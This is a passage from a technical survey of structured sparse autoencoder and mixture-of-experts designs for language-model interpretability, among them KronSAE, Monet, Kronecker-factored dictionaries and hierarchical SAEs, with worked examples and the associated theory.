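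Of the standard scores, the absorption score comes closest to testing co-activation, because it measures whether a broad latent stays active alongside a narrow one. However, it doesn't measure whether unrelated latents also activate. If KronSAE kept "starts with S" and "short" active together by also activating an unrelated latent, the score would not necessarily worsen.

To compare how interpretable the latents are, Kurochkin and colleagues took 3,072 latents from each of two 32,000-latent dictionaries for layer 14 of Qwen. The KronSAE had heads of 4 by 4. They then followed a common procedure:

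1. Collect the text around each latent's activations.
2. Show a language model, Qwen3-14B, 16 examples with activations above the latent's median and ask for a short description.
3. In the *detection* test, give the model the description and new texts, and ask on which ones the latent is active.
4. In the *fuzzing* test, highlight words in a text and ask whether the latent really fires on them.

Both scores average the accuracy on true and false examples. KronSAE's latents scored higher than the TopK SAE's, and as $m$ increased, the scores rose but reconstruction got worse. KronSAE's latents were also active less often and on a narrower range of tokens. In both dictionaries, such latents tend to score higher, so part of KronSAE's gain may come from narrower latents rather than a better match to the network's concepts.

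These tests also provide little evidence about excluded combinations. They evaluate one latent at a time, on at most 64 active and 64 inactive examples. If a latent is a false companion on 1 percent of the inputs where it fires, the 64 active examples would include fewer than one such case on average.

### Correlated concepts share heads

Kurochkin and colleagues present the Kronecker structure as a prior that puts correlated concepts together. On 5,000 texts, they found that latents had higher average correlations with others in the same head than with latents elsewhere. Part of this difference comes from the architecture, because latents in the same row share a base pre-latent. Even an untrained KronSAE showed the pattern, though training made it stronger.

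Comparing KronSAE with a flat dictionary is more informative, because a TopK SAE has no shared factors. Latents that are correlated in the TopK SAE tend to be in the same KronSAE head, so the prior captures relationships that also appear without it. But the result doesn't show whether the correlated latents share a row or column or lie on a diagonal, so the grouping could either reduce conflicts or add to them.

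A synthetic experiment tested whether KronSAE recovers a known correlation structure:

1. Choose a covariance matrix $S$ for 256 features, in which blocks of features vary together.
2. Generate sparse vectors and mix them so that they have this structure.
3. Train a small network to compress the vectors into 64 dimensions and rebuild them.
4. Train a TopK SAE and several KronSAEs, each with 256 latents and $K = 8$, on the 64-dimensional activations.
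5. Match the latents to the small network's features, and compute the similarity matrix $C$ of the atoms.

The final comparison uses the RV coefficient,

$$\mathrm{RV}(S, C) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(SC)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(S^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(C^2)}},$$

which is the cosine similarity between two matrices when each is read as one long list of numbers. It equals 1 if the matrices are proportional. The results below are averages over eight covariance matrices, with standard deviations.

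| Model | RV coefficient |
|---|---|
| The small network itself | 0.59 ± 0.17 |
| TopK SAE | 0.12 ± 0.02 |
| KronSAE, 8 heads of 2 by 16 | 0.17 ± 0.04 |
| KronSAE, 2 heads of 4 by 32 | 0.22 ± 0.07 |
| KronSAE, 4 heads of 8 by 8 | 0.23 ± 0.08 |
| KronSAE, 4 heads of 2 by 32 | 0.30 ± 0.12 |

Every KronSAE did better than the TopK SAE on average, though all were well below the small network. The first version of the paper reported a wider gap, 0.358 against 0.038, but it used a different set-up and a simpler way of matching latents.

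The data suited KronSAE because they came in correlated groups, and Kurochkin and colleagues describe the experiment mainly as a sanity check. KronSAE also starts with some of the structure that the test measures. Each initial atom is the sum of a base row and an extension row, so two atoms that share a base start with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 if the rows are otherwise unrelated. The results don't include an untrained KronSAE, which would show how much of the RV coefficient comes from this starting point.

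### What the latents of one head detect

A Kronecker latent is supposed to work like a logical AND of its two pre-latents. Kurochkin and colleagues give several tables of such compositions. In one, they pair extension 2 of head 3, described as scientific instruments, acronyms and critical numbers in technical texts, with each of the head's four bases.

| Base pre-latent | Resulting latent | Detection score |
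|---|---|---|
| Punctuation and line breaks | Survival rates and life expectancy | 0.88 |
| Numbers, as digits or words | Digits and decimal points in quantities | 0.86 |
| Actions and adverbs of emphasis | Space telescopes and other astronomical instruments | 0.90 |
| Forms of "to have" | Antiretroviral drugs and viral infections | 0.87 |

Only the second row looks like an ordinary intersection, since both pre-latents respond to numbers. The latent in the third row keeps the extension's theme of instruments but takes nothing obvious from the base. The latents in the first and fourth rows have medical meanings that neither description mentions. In another head, a base for decimal digits and a geographical extension combine into a latent for the state of Illinois, with a score of 0.95.

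The latents are still intersections in the mathematical sense, apart from the tiny offset in the published code. But a weak pre-latent can be enough to activate a latent if the other is strong. For example, pre-latents of 1 and 25 give the same score as two pre-latents of 5. Because the descriptions come from examples with above-median activations, a base labelled "forms of *to have*" may respond weakly to drug names even though its description doesn't mention them. Kurochkin and colleagues also don't rule out artefacts of the data or the labelling.

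Each published table stays within a single row or column of a head, where any subset can be active. None of the tables shows a diagonal pair, so they show only combinations that the head does not restrict.

### A transcoder with product keys

No plain SAE with a product-key encoder appears to have been published. The closest system is a transcoder that EleutherAI trained on three layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, using 0.3 billion tokens. EleutherAI compared it with flat TopK transcoders.

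With the same number of latents, the product-key version trained faster than a flat transcoder but reconstructed worse. It could have up to four times as many latents and still train faster, and some of these larger versions had a lower error. This didn't hold on every layer, and the largest versions were both slower and less accurate than flat ones. EleutherAI expected that longer training would not close the gap, and was unsure whether product keys were worth using.

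In a large grid, almost every pair of latents is diagonal, so exclusion could explain the worse reconstruction, but the much smaller encoder could explain it just as well. Testing a flat transcoder with the same encoder size, or a product-key version with richer scores, would help distinguish these explanations.

EleutherAI also scored descriptions of 200 random latents from each transcoder. The product-key latents scored slightly higher throughout. Latents in the same group had more similar atoms and descriptions than latents in different groups, as in KronSAE's heads.

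### Monet composes its experts from shared halves

A *mixture-of-experts* layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) built a language model with 262,144 experts in each layer, hoping each would specialise in one subject. Monet is trained with this sparse structure built in, whereas an SAE describes a network that has already been trained.

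The experts form a grid of 512 by 512. In the *horizontal* version, each expert combines one of 512 bottom halves with one of 512 top halves:

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j .$$

The bottom half, $U_i$ and $b_i$, turns the activation $x$ into a few hidden values. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on these, and the top half, $V_j$ and $c_j$, writes the result back. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, each expert has 16 hidden values, so the two sets of halves hold about 34 million weights per layer. Separate experts of the same size would need about 17 billion. In the *vertical* version, each half supplies half of an expert's hidden values and half of its output.

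One router assigns weights $g_i$ to the first halves and another assigns weights $g'_j$ to the second halves. Expert $(i,j)$ gets the weight $g_i\,g'_j$. If the first router gives 0.7 and 0.3 to two halves and the second gives 0.6 and 0.4, the four experts have these weights:

| | Second half A (0.6) | Second half B (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| **First half 1 (0.7)** | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| **First half 2 (0.3)** | 0.18 | 0.12 |

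KronSAE applies TopK to the products, which can remove some corners of a rectangle. Monet keeps every combination of the selected halves, so the active experts in one routing head always form a full rectangle, and if two diagonally opposite experts are active, the experts at the other two corners are too.

Using several routing heads reduces this problem, as in a product-key memory. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has eight heads, so it can activate at most eight mutually diagonal experts without companions.

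Experts also share weights, which KronSAE's atoms do not. All 512 experts in a row compute the same hidden values and differ only in what they compute from them. Removing expert $(i,j)$ therefore sets only the weight of that pairing to zero and leaves both of its halves in place, since 1,022 other experts each use one of them.

Monet performs slightly worse on general benchmarks than a conventional model of similar size trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The vertical version averaged 0.478 on eight benchmarks, and the conventional model averaged 0.484. At about four billion parameters, the averages were 0.511 for Monet and 0.520 for the conventional model.

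### What happens after removing experts

Park and colleagues tested specialisation by removing experts and measuring which abilities got worse. They assigned an expert to a subject if its routing weight there was at least twice that in any other subject. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that they divided into 14 subjects, removing a subject's experts lowered accuracy in that subject by 2.7 percentage points on average. The drop was 5.5 points for chemistry and 0.8 for law. Accuracy in most other subjects changed by less than two points.

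The 1.4-billion-parameter model answers only about 35 percent of the questions correctly, and guessing would give 25 percent. It has little knowledge to lose, so even these small drops mean that removal affects a noticeable part of it in some subjects.

Removing latents from Gemma Scope's SAEs hurt performance in almost all subjects, which Park and colleagues attribute to the SAEs' incomplete reconstruction. This makes the test a poor comparison of how specialised the units are, because inserting Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents, without removing any, already cut the benchmark average from 0.571 to 0.473 or 0.337, depending on where they were inserted in the model.

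Results for programming languages were stronger. In a version trained on code, removing the Python experts lowered the share of Python problems solved within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points. Across six languages, removing one language's experts lowered that language's score by 9.1 to 30.6 points and the other languages' scores by an average of 0.6 to 1.8 points. Without the Python experts, the model completed one Python function with shell commands and another with C-style code. Some of the loss may therefore come from writing in the wrong language rather than losing the ability to solve the problem.

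To reduce toxic output, Park and colleagues removed experts whose routing weights correlated with toxicity scores. They tested the edited model on 1,200 difficult prompts, generating 25 continuations for each. The table gives the results for the toxic prompts.

| Experts removed | Average of the highest toxicity score per prompt | Share of prompts with a toxic continuation | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
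| None | 0.795 | 93% | 0.478 |
| 1.0% | 0.767 | 91% | 0.479 |
| 4.1% | 0.657 | 77% | 0.478 |
| 14.4% | 0.552 | 56% | 0.467 |

Removing 4.1 percent of experts reduced toxicity without measurably reducing general ability, so the effect isn't just general damage. Removing 1 percent did little, and even with 14.4 percent removed, more than half of the prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation, so toxicity is not concentrated in a few experts.

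The product structure makes the count of specialised experts harder to interpret. Suppose one first half and one second half are each 1.5 times as likely to be chosen for biology texts as for texts on any other subject. If the two choices are otherwise independent, the expert that combines them is 2.25 times as likely to be chosen for biology texts, so it counts as a biology expert even though neither half would on its own. Thousands of specialised experts can therefore arise from far fewer mildly specialised halves.

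Park and colleagues also show individual experts with clear themes, such as US states or chemical compounds. In one layer group of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, one expert responds to "Bay" in place names and another to "Bay" in "Bayesian". These experts, numbered 48,936 and 54,136, are in different rows and columns of the grid, which makes them a diagonal pair. The pairing is harmless as long as no single token needs both experts. These are selected examples, and Park and colleagues leave quantitatively evaluating the experts' descriptions to future work.

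None of the removal tests examines such pairs, because they remove thousands of experts at once and measure the average effect on a subject. Monet's success also doesn't show that a product structure suits an ordinary language model, since Monet's concepts could form to fit the grid during training.

### Specialisation without shared halves

Part of Monet's specialisation may come from sparse routing alone rather than its product structure. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons in ordinary mixture-of-experts models respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in conventional models, where every neuron processes every token.

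PEER, the design in *Mixture of A Million Experts* (2024), uses product keys to choose among single-neuron experts. Every expert has its own weights, so PEER restricts the supports but not what an expert can compute. There is little evidence on whether its experts are interpretable. *Interpretable by Construction*, a progress report on a design that builds on PEER and Monet, describes groups of experts that specialise in code, biomedical text or academic citations without being assigned those subjects. The models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the report describes single experts with one meaning as still a goal.

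A comment on that report raises a problem for all such models. If two experts often fire together, training can give the pair a meaning of its own. One expert alone might mean "dog", the other "cat", and both together "bird". In a product grid, an expert that fires only because the grid forces it to fire with another could become part of such a code, and a researcher who removed it as noise would change the meaning. The developer proposes to detect these codes by checking whether experts fire together more often than their separate frequencies predict. That test would also flag pairs that the grid forces together and experts whose concepts are merely correlated, such as "contract" and "formal tone".

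Designers can also factor the experts' weights and leave the router unrestricted. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) builds the weights of all $N$ experts from shared components but gives each expert its own router score, so the diagonal rule does not apply. With 256 experts in each layer of a GPT-2 model, the method needs 57 million weights instead of the 14.5 billion that separate experts would need.

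To measure specialisation, the study switched off one expert at a time in image classifiers and recorded the relative loss of accuracy for each of 1,000 classes. It then calculated the distance from the ideal, in which one class loses all its accuracy and the others lose none. The distance is 0.5 if switching off an expert halves the accuracy of one class and affects no others, and 0.71 if it halves the accuracy of two. The average distance fell steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024. Specialisation therefore does not require a product router. For language models, the study gives only qualitative evidence, consisting of example tokens for individual experts.

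Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, used a similar idea to replace layers of trained language models. In their Mixture of Decoders, expert $n$ has the weights

$$W_n = D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n),$$

where all experts share the matrix $D$ and each has its own vector $c_n$, which rescales the outputs of $D$ one coordinate at a time. TopK then selects any $K$ experts. Across four models with up to three billion parameters, the design approximated the original layers better than transcoders of equal size and sparsity, and it performed about as well on 34 probing and steering tasks.

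An active expert here is harder to interpret than an active latent, because it applies a whole matrix to a dense set of hidden values, while a latent adds a single direction. The router also takes as much compute as a flat encoder, since it has one row for each of up to 86,000 experts. Factoring the weights reduces memory use without excluding any supports, but KronSAE and product keys reduce the encoder's compute only by making scores depend on one another.

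## When the atoms themselves are factored

KronSAE and product keys factor the encoder and leave every atom free, so they limit which latents can be active together but not which directions the dictionary can contain. A designer can instead build the atoms from shared parts, which limits the directions but not the combinations of active latents. Image researchers studied such dictionaries long before SAEs and call them *separable* or *Kronecker-structured*.

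Despite its name, KronSAE is not one of them, because Kurochkin and colleagues use sums of factors only to initialise its atoms. Keeping the sums throughout training would have created an ambiguity. If $f$, $g$, $c$ and $p$ are the parts for "French", "German", "contract" and "poem", then

$$(f + c) + (g + p) = (f + p) + (g + c),$$

so a French contract with a German poem would give the same activation as a French poem with a German contract. Scaling the atoms to unit length changes the strengths but doesn't remove the ambiguity. Atoms built as products do not have this problem.

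### Atoms as products

The *Kronecker product* $a \otimes b$ of two vectors lists every product of an entry of $a$ with an entry of $b$. For $a = (2, 1)$ and $b = (1, 3)$, it is $(2, 6, 1, 3)$. Arranging this vector as a grid gives the rows $(2, 6)$ and $(1, 3)$, both multiples of $b$. The rows of such a grid are always proportional to one another.

A Kronecker-structured dictionary $D = A \otimes B$ has one atom $a_i \otimes b_j$ for each pair of a column $a_i$ of $A$ and a column $b_j$ of $B$. Suppose activations have 4,096 entries, arranged as a 64 by 64 grid, and each factor has 64 rows and 128 columns. The dictionary then has $128 \times 128 = 16{,}384$ atoms. A free dictionary of this size stores about 67 million numbers, while the two factors together store $2 \times 64 \times 128 = 16{,}384$, or one number per atom.

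Factoring a dictionary reduces its parameter count more when the data has more axes. *Identifiability of Kronecker-structured Dictionaries for Tensor Data* (Shakeri, Sarwate and Bajwa, 2017) considers images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels recorded at 32 wavelengths. By the paper's formulas, the smallest free dictionary that spans such images has about $10^{15}$ parameters, and a factored one has about 2.1 million.

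Factored atoms also take less computation to score. If $X$ is the activation as a grid, the inner product of the activation with atom $(i,j)$ is $a_i^\top X b_j$, and the product $A^\top X B$ gives all 16,384 scores at once. This takes about 1.6 million multiplications instead of 67 million. The scores are not products of two separate numbers, so the diagonal rule from the Kronecker encoder does not apply. For example, suppose the columns for French and German are perpendicular, and so are the columns for contract and poem. An activation made of "French contract" and "German poem" then has scores of exactly zero for "French poem" and "German contract".

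### One poor factor is enough

The overlap between two product atoms is the product of the overlaps between their parts:

$$\langle a_i \otimes b_j,\; a_k \otimes b_l \rangle = \langle a_i, a_k \rangle \, \langle b_j, b_l \rangle .$$

If both atoms use the same unit vector $b_j$, the second overlap is 1, so the atoms overlap as much as $a_i$ and $a_k$ do. The dictionary's coherence, the largest overlap between any two of its atoms, is therefore the larger of the two factors' coherences. Jokar and Mehrmann (2009) prove this in *Sparse representation of solutions of Kronecker product systems*.

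Suppose the columns for "French" and "Italian" overlap by 0.5, and those for "contract" and "poem" by 0.1.

| Pair of atoms | Overlap |
|---|---|
| French contract and Italian contract | 0.5 |
| French contract and French poem | 0.1 |
| French contract and Italian poem | 0.05 |

The last pair is diagonal. A Kronecker encoder cannot activate a diagonal pair alone, but with factored atoms, diagonal pairs are the easiest to tell apart and pairs that share a row or column are the hardest.

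If one factor has a coherence of 0.5, recovery is guaranteed for only one active latent, and improving the other factor doesn't help. Even the best factor with 64 rows and 128 columns has a coherence of at least 0.089, which limits the guarantee to at most six active latents. A free dictionary with 16,384 atoms in 4,096 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.0135, which limits the guarantee to at most 37.

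The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. Codes with $K$ active latents are unique if the spark exceeds $2K$. Suppose the columns of $B$ for "contract", "letter" and "contractual letter" lie in one plane, so that some combination of them is zero:

$$c_1 b_1 + c_2 b_2 + c_3 b_3 = 0 .$$

Taking the Kronecker product with the column for "French" gives

$$c_1 (a_1 \otimes b_1) + c_2 (a_1 \otimes b_2) + c_3 (a_1 \otimes b_3) = a_1 \otimes 0 = 0 ,$$

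so the three French atoms are dependent too. The same is true for each of the 128 columns of $A$, so one flaw in $B$ appears 128 times in the dictionary. Jokar and Mehrmann prove that no smaller dependent set can arise, provided each factor has linearly dependent columns of its own. The spark of the product is then the smaller of the two sparks.

A factor with 64 rows has a spark of at most 65, so it can guarantee unique codes only up to $K = 32$. A free dictionary in 4,096 dimensions can guarantee them up to $K = 2{,}048$. A limit of 32 might be acceptable for an SAE, but the three dependent columns above would reduce it to 1.

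The restricted isometry constant, which measures how much a dictionary distorts the lengths of sparse codes, also gets worse. If both factors have a constant of 0.1, the product's constant is at least 0.1 by a result of Jokar and Mehrmann, and at most 0.21 by a bound in Duarte and Eldar's survey.

These guarantees all cover the worst case, where the troublesome atoms share a row or column. If the active latents are scattered over the grid, recovery may work much better than guaranteed.

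### Learning from fewer samples

A factored dictionary has these weaker guarantees, but it needs less data. *Minimax Lower Bounds on Dictionary Learning for Tensor Data* (Shakeri, Bajwa and Sarwate, 2016) derives a lower bound on the error of any learning method, assuming that a Kronecker-structured dictionary generated the data and that the noise is Gaussian. Under this bound, the number of samples needed grows with the number of parameters in the factors rather than in the whole dictionary.

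Their own algorithm for two factors shows why a factored dictionary can be learned from fewer samples. To learn $A$, it cuts each sample into shorter pieces, one for each row of $B$, and every piece gives information about $A$. In the language example, every French text helps determine the French part of all 128 French atoms. In simulations with 128, 256 and 512 atoms, the algorithm had much lower error than a method for free dictionaries. The theorem for this algorithm covers only an easy case, in which the true factors are close to identity matrices and every strength is $-1$, 0 or 1.

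The 2017 paper gives a sample size sufficient to recover both factors. It assumes *separable sparsity*, meaning the active latents occupy every intersection of the chosen rows and columns. A Kronecker encoder allows the same supports before TopK. *Learning Mixtures of Separable Dictionaries for Tensor Data* (Ghassemi, Shakeri and colleagues, 2019) replaces separable sparsity with random supports, but it guarantees recovery only of the whole dictionary, not of the separate factors.

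In the table, $m$ and $p$ are the numbers of rows and columns of the whole dictionary, and $m_k$ and $p_k$ are those of factor $k$. The orders omit constants and hold for a fixed error in the whole dictionary. The last column uses the example with 16,384 atoms.

| Bound | Supports | Factored | Free | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary for any method | Any | $\sum_k m_k p_k$ | $mp$ | 4,096 times |
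| Sufficient for both factors | Full rectangles | $p \, \max_k m_k p_k^3$ | $mp^3$ | 8,192 times |
| Sufficient for the whole dictionary | Random | $p^2 \sum_k m_k p_k$ | $mp^3$ | 4,096 times |

The two sufficient bounds may be loose, so the real reductions could differ. The bounds are also local, meaning they show that the loss has a minimum near the true dictionary, but training that starts far away may not find it.

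Needing fewer samples is less of an advantage for SAEs than for hyperspectral images, because a language model can easily produce billions of activations. It matters more for rare concepts. A concept that occurs once in ten million tokens has only 100 examples in a billion tokens, and a factored dictionary could combine these with examples of related concepts. If the data had Icelandic texts and sonnets but no Icelandic sonnets, the dictionary would still contain an atom for "Icelandic sonnet". Whether that atom points in the right direction depends on whether the network itself combines the two concepts by multiplication.

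### What happened with images

*Separable Dictionary Learning* (2013) compares a free dictionary with a factored one. Both had 256 atoms for image patches of 8 by 8 pixels and were trained on the same data, but the free dictionary had 16,384 parameters and the factored one had 256. The factored dictionary was slightly worse at removing noise from images. *Learning Co-Sparse Analysis Operators with Separable Structures* (2015) reports a similarly small drop in performance for factored filters, which produce mostly zeros when applied to an image.

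The choice of factors can matter more. *Efficient and Parallel Separable Dictionary Learning* (2020) tested factored dictionaries on standard images with mild noise (a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 34.2 decibels).

| Image | Factors of 8 by 16 | Orthonormal factors of 8 by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | 37.7 | 38.4 |
| Barbara | 33.0 | 37.9 |
| Boat | 34.0 | 37.0 |
| Peppers | 36.4 | 37.4 |
| House | 37.4 | 38.9 |

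The larger factors did worse on every image, and on two images the result was worse than the noisy input. Orthonormal factors have perpendicular columns and therefore no coherence, which may explain part of the difference. However, the two versions also learn their factors differently.

Images suit product atoms because they have real rows and columns. A horizontal or vertical edge is the product of a pattern across the rows and a pattern across the columns, but a diagonal edge is not. Ghassemi and colleagues show that factored atoms cannot reconstruct diagonal structures perfectly.

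### A direction that is not a product

No single product atom can match a concept whose direction is not a product. For example, the direction $(1, 0, 0, 1)$, scaled to unit length and written as a 2×2 grid, has rows proportional to $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. These rows are not proportional to each other, so no product atom can equal the direction. The closest product atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it. The atoms $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,0,1)$ together reconstruct it exactly if both are active at equal strength.

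Larger grids make this problem worse. Standard results on random matrices imply that the product vector closest to a random direction in a 64 by 64 grid typically has a cosine similarity of only 0.24 with that direction, so it captures about 6 percent of the squared length. Capturing half takes about 12 product atoms, even if we can pick any atoms we like for that direction.

The concept therefore splits into fragments that are active together on every input where it occurs. With $K = 32$, a concept that needs 12 latents takes up more than a third of the code. Other concepts may use the same atoms, so a researcher who looks at one latent at a time could find only vague or mixed meanings. But the fragments stay in fixed proportions, so a linear classifier trained on the latents can still find the concept as long as TopK keeps enough of the fragments.

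### Sums of Kronecker products

Ghassemi and colleagues relax the constraint by adding several Kronecker products:

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{r} A_k \otimes B_k .$$

A dictionary's *separation rank* is the smallest number of terms needed to produce it. If we allow $r$ terms, each atom is a sum of up to $r$ products. The strict version has $r = 1$, and with enough terms any dictionary is possible. The direction $(1,0,0,1)$ needs two terms.

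In the example with 16,384 atoms, a dictionary with four terms has 65,536 parameters, still about 1,000 times fewer than a free dictionary. The number of samples that is sufficient also grows in proportion to $r$. But four products capture only about a fifth of the squared length of a random direction, and the atoms would also have to share their parts, so a small $r$ helps only if the concepts' directions are close to products to begin with.

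Ghassemi and colleagues use two methods. The first imposes a hard constraint by fixing $r$ and learning the factors directly. The second applies a soft preference by learning a free dictionary with a penalty that favours a low separation rank. They report that sums of products can represent data better than a free dictionary while using fewer parameters, but their theoretical reduction in the number of samples needed applies only to the hard constraint.

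Adding terms has unpredictable effects on the spark. Jokar and Mehrmann give one example in which two dictionaries with a spark of 2 add up to one with a spark of 5, and another in which two with a spark of 5 add up to one with a spark of 2.

### Does an activation vector have axes?

The 64 by 64 grid in the example was arbitrary, because nothing in a language model's architecture makes one arrangement of the residual stream's entries more natural than another. Suppose we shuffled the entries and rearranged all the weights that read from or write to the residual stream in the same way. The model would produce exactly the same outputs, and a flat dictionary would fit the shuffled activations equally well. A Kronecker-structured dictionary might not, because entries that used to share a row would no longer do so.

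Stacking activations from several layers gives an array with two axes, one for the layer and one for the position in the vector. A product atom represents a direction that stays the same across layers while its strength changes. This is plausible for a concept that one layer writes and later layers leave unchanged, but not for one that later layers rotate into a new direction.

A designer could also learn the axes by rotating the activations before applying the factored dictionary. In 4,096 dimensions, the rotation matrix has about 16.8 million entries, a quarter as many as the free dictionary. Rotation doesn't change the overlaps between atoms, so they must still be products. "French contract" and "Italian contract" would have to overlap exactly as much as "French poem" and "Italian poem", and the same would hold for every other text type. Researchers could check whether the atoms of a trained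 flat SAE come close to this pattern before imposing it on a new dictionary.

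## Trees: a narrow feature needs its broad one

Factored atoms restrict which directions a dictionary contains. A tree restricts the supports instead, and it does so by meaning. Each narrow latent, the *child*, has a broader latent as its *parent*, and the child can be active only on inputs where the parent is active too:

$$z_{\text{child}} > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; z_{\text{parent}} > 0 .$$

"Corgi" can be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" may in turn require "animal". This rule excludes only one of the four on/off combinations of a parent and child, the one where the child is on and the parent is off. Two latents in different branches can still be active together if their parents are also active.

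A tree rules out a narrow latent firing without its broad one, which is what happens in complete feature absorption. Placing "short" under "starts with S" therefore keeps the broad latent active on that word. But the tree also rules out the correct description of any input where the narrow concept really does occur without the broad one, so the constraint's value depends on how often the network's own concepts violate it.

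### Do language models represent hierarchies?

The main evidence comes from work in 2024 by Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and co-authors (not the team behind Monet). Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build on it and summarise the finding. A language model represents a category such as "dog" in two ways. One is a direction that indicates whether the category applies at all. The other is a small subspace in which each breed has its own point, and these points form the corners of a polytope (a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a pyramid). A narrow concept is then a sum,

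$$v_{\text{corgi}} = v_{\text{dog}} + v_{\text{corgi}\,\mid\,\text{dog}} ,$$

where the second term specifies which kind of dog it is. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), the hierarchy appears as orthogonality, meaning that the refinement is perpendicular to the broad direction.

If this held for every concept, each "corgi" activation would contain the "dog" direction, and the tree rule would exclude nothing that the network represents. But a network's hierarchy need not match word definitions or biological taxonomy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the geometry to which words appear together. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues found a similar effect in CLIP, an image model that learned from captions (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, 2026).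 One broad latent covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables, apparently because all are associated with the word "pool".

### Three designs

The *H-SAE* of Muchane and colleagues attaches a small dictionary to each parent. It encodes an activation $x$ in four steps:

1. A top-level SAE scores all the parents and keeps the 32 highest.
2. For each active parent $j$, a matrix $P_j$ maps $x$ into a small subspace, which has four dimensions if the parent has 16 children.
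3. A small SAE $S_j$ scores the children in that subspace and keeps only the best one.
4. A second matrix $Q_j$ maps the result back to full size, and the decoder adds it to the parent's contribution.

With $\mathcal{A}$ as the set of active parents, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} \Big( z_j d_j + Q_j\, S_j(P_j x) \Big) .$$

The children add almost no computation because the encoder skips those whose parents are off. Activations in Gemma 2-2B have 2,304 entries, so scoring 16,384 parents takes about 38 million multiplications. Adding 16 children to each parent raises this by about 0.6 million. A flat encoder for the same 278,528 latents would need about 640 million.

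Step 3 prevents two children of the same parent from being active together, which a tree does not require. Muchane and colleagues chose this restriction to match the polytope, where a concept sits at one corner at a time. It also suits the small subspace, because sixteen directions in four dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.45, and at that level the guarantee from compressed sensing covers only one active latent.

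*Tree SAE* divides a single dictionary into two or four layers. Each latent's parent is either a latent in an earlier layer or an imaginary root that is always on. After the encoder scores the latents, a gate sets a child to zero if its parent is zero. Siblings can be active at the same time.

A gate can leave a child permanently off if its parent rarely fires. During training, *Tree SAE* therefore periodically reassigns dead children, those inactive for more than ten million tokens. For each potential parent, it adds up the reconstruction error on the inputs where that parent is active, then assigns children so that each has as much error as possible left to correct. If two parents have totals of 90 and 30, for example, four children are best divided three to one, which gives each child a share of 30. The assignment is based on the remaining error, not on whether a parent and child are related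 in meaning. Halfway through training, *Tree SAE* attaches all remaining dead latents to the root, where they can fire freely.

The third design has no gate. Bussmann and colleagues introduced the Matryoshka SAE in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). It orders the latents and requires several nested sections of the dictionary, each starting from the first latent, to reconstruct the activation alone. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which applies the method to a medical model, gives the loss as

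$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - (W_{1:m}\, z_{1:m} + b) \rVert_2^2 ,$$

plus an auxiliary term. Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of section sizes, and $W_{1:m}$ and $z_{1:m}$ are the first $m$ atoms and activations. The sizes can be fixed in advance or drawn at random for each batch.

The word "short" shows how this loss discourages absorption. As before, its activation is $w_1 + w_2$, where $w_1$ is "starts with S" and $w_2$ is "short". Suppose the first section contains the broad latent and the second adds the narrow one.

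| Solution | Error of first section | Error of whole dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both latents active, with atoms $w_1$ and $w_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Broad latent off, narrow atom absorbs $w_1$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Both solutions would have zero reconstruction error under an ordinary loss, and a sparsity penalty would be lower for the second. The nested loss is lower for the first, but it does not rule out any solution.

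| Design | Child without its parent | Two siblings together |
|---|---|---|
| H-SAE | Excluded | Excluded |
| Tree SAE | Excluded, unless the child hangs from the root | Allowed |
| Matryoshka SAE | Allowed | Allowed |

### A contract without formal tone

Suppose almost all contracts in the training text are formal, and the dictionary ends up with "contract" as a child of "formal tone". The network then reads a joking text message in which two friends agree on a bet. It represents "contract" with strength 3 and "casual tone" with strength 2, but not "formal tone". If the three directions are perpendicular, the activation is $x = (0, 3, 2)$, with entries for formal tone, contract and casual tone.

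A flat dictionary with these three atoms reconstructs $x$ exactly from two active latents. Under the tree rule, "contract" cannot be active while "formal tone" is off, which leaves three main outcomes:

| Outcome | Active latents | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The parent fires falsely | formal tone 0.1, contract 3, casual tone 2 | 0.01 |
| A second "contract" latent exists under "casual tone" | casual tone 2, second contract latent 3 | 0 |
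| The concept stays in the error | casual tone 2 | 9 |

A false activation of the parent can be tiny and add very little error, because the gate opens whenever the parent is above zero. The parent must still be among the latents that TopK keeps, which may be hard with such a weak score. In an H-SAE, the child's strength does not depend on the parent's strength, so a parent could end up only switching its children on and off. Muchane and colleagues discourage this by penalizing the error in reconstructing the input from the parents alone.

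Duplication leaves the reconstruction intact but splits the concept between latents. If 5 percent of contracts are casual, the main latent misses all of them, and a test on ordinary contracts would not reveal the gap. The dictionary needs a separate latent for the casual contracts, which is worthwhile only if they are common enough.

In the third case, the dictionary loses 69 percent of the activation's squared length. If casual contracts are rare, this barely lowers the explained variance, so training puts little pressure on the dictionary to correct it. Tree SAE's reassignment would not help either, because it moves only dead latents, and a "contract" latent that works on 95 percent of contracts is not dead.

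A Matryoshka SAE does not have this problem. If "contract" is in a later section than the two tones, the first section has an error of 9 whether or not the "contract" latent is active, and a false activation of "formal tone" would only increase that error.

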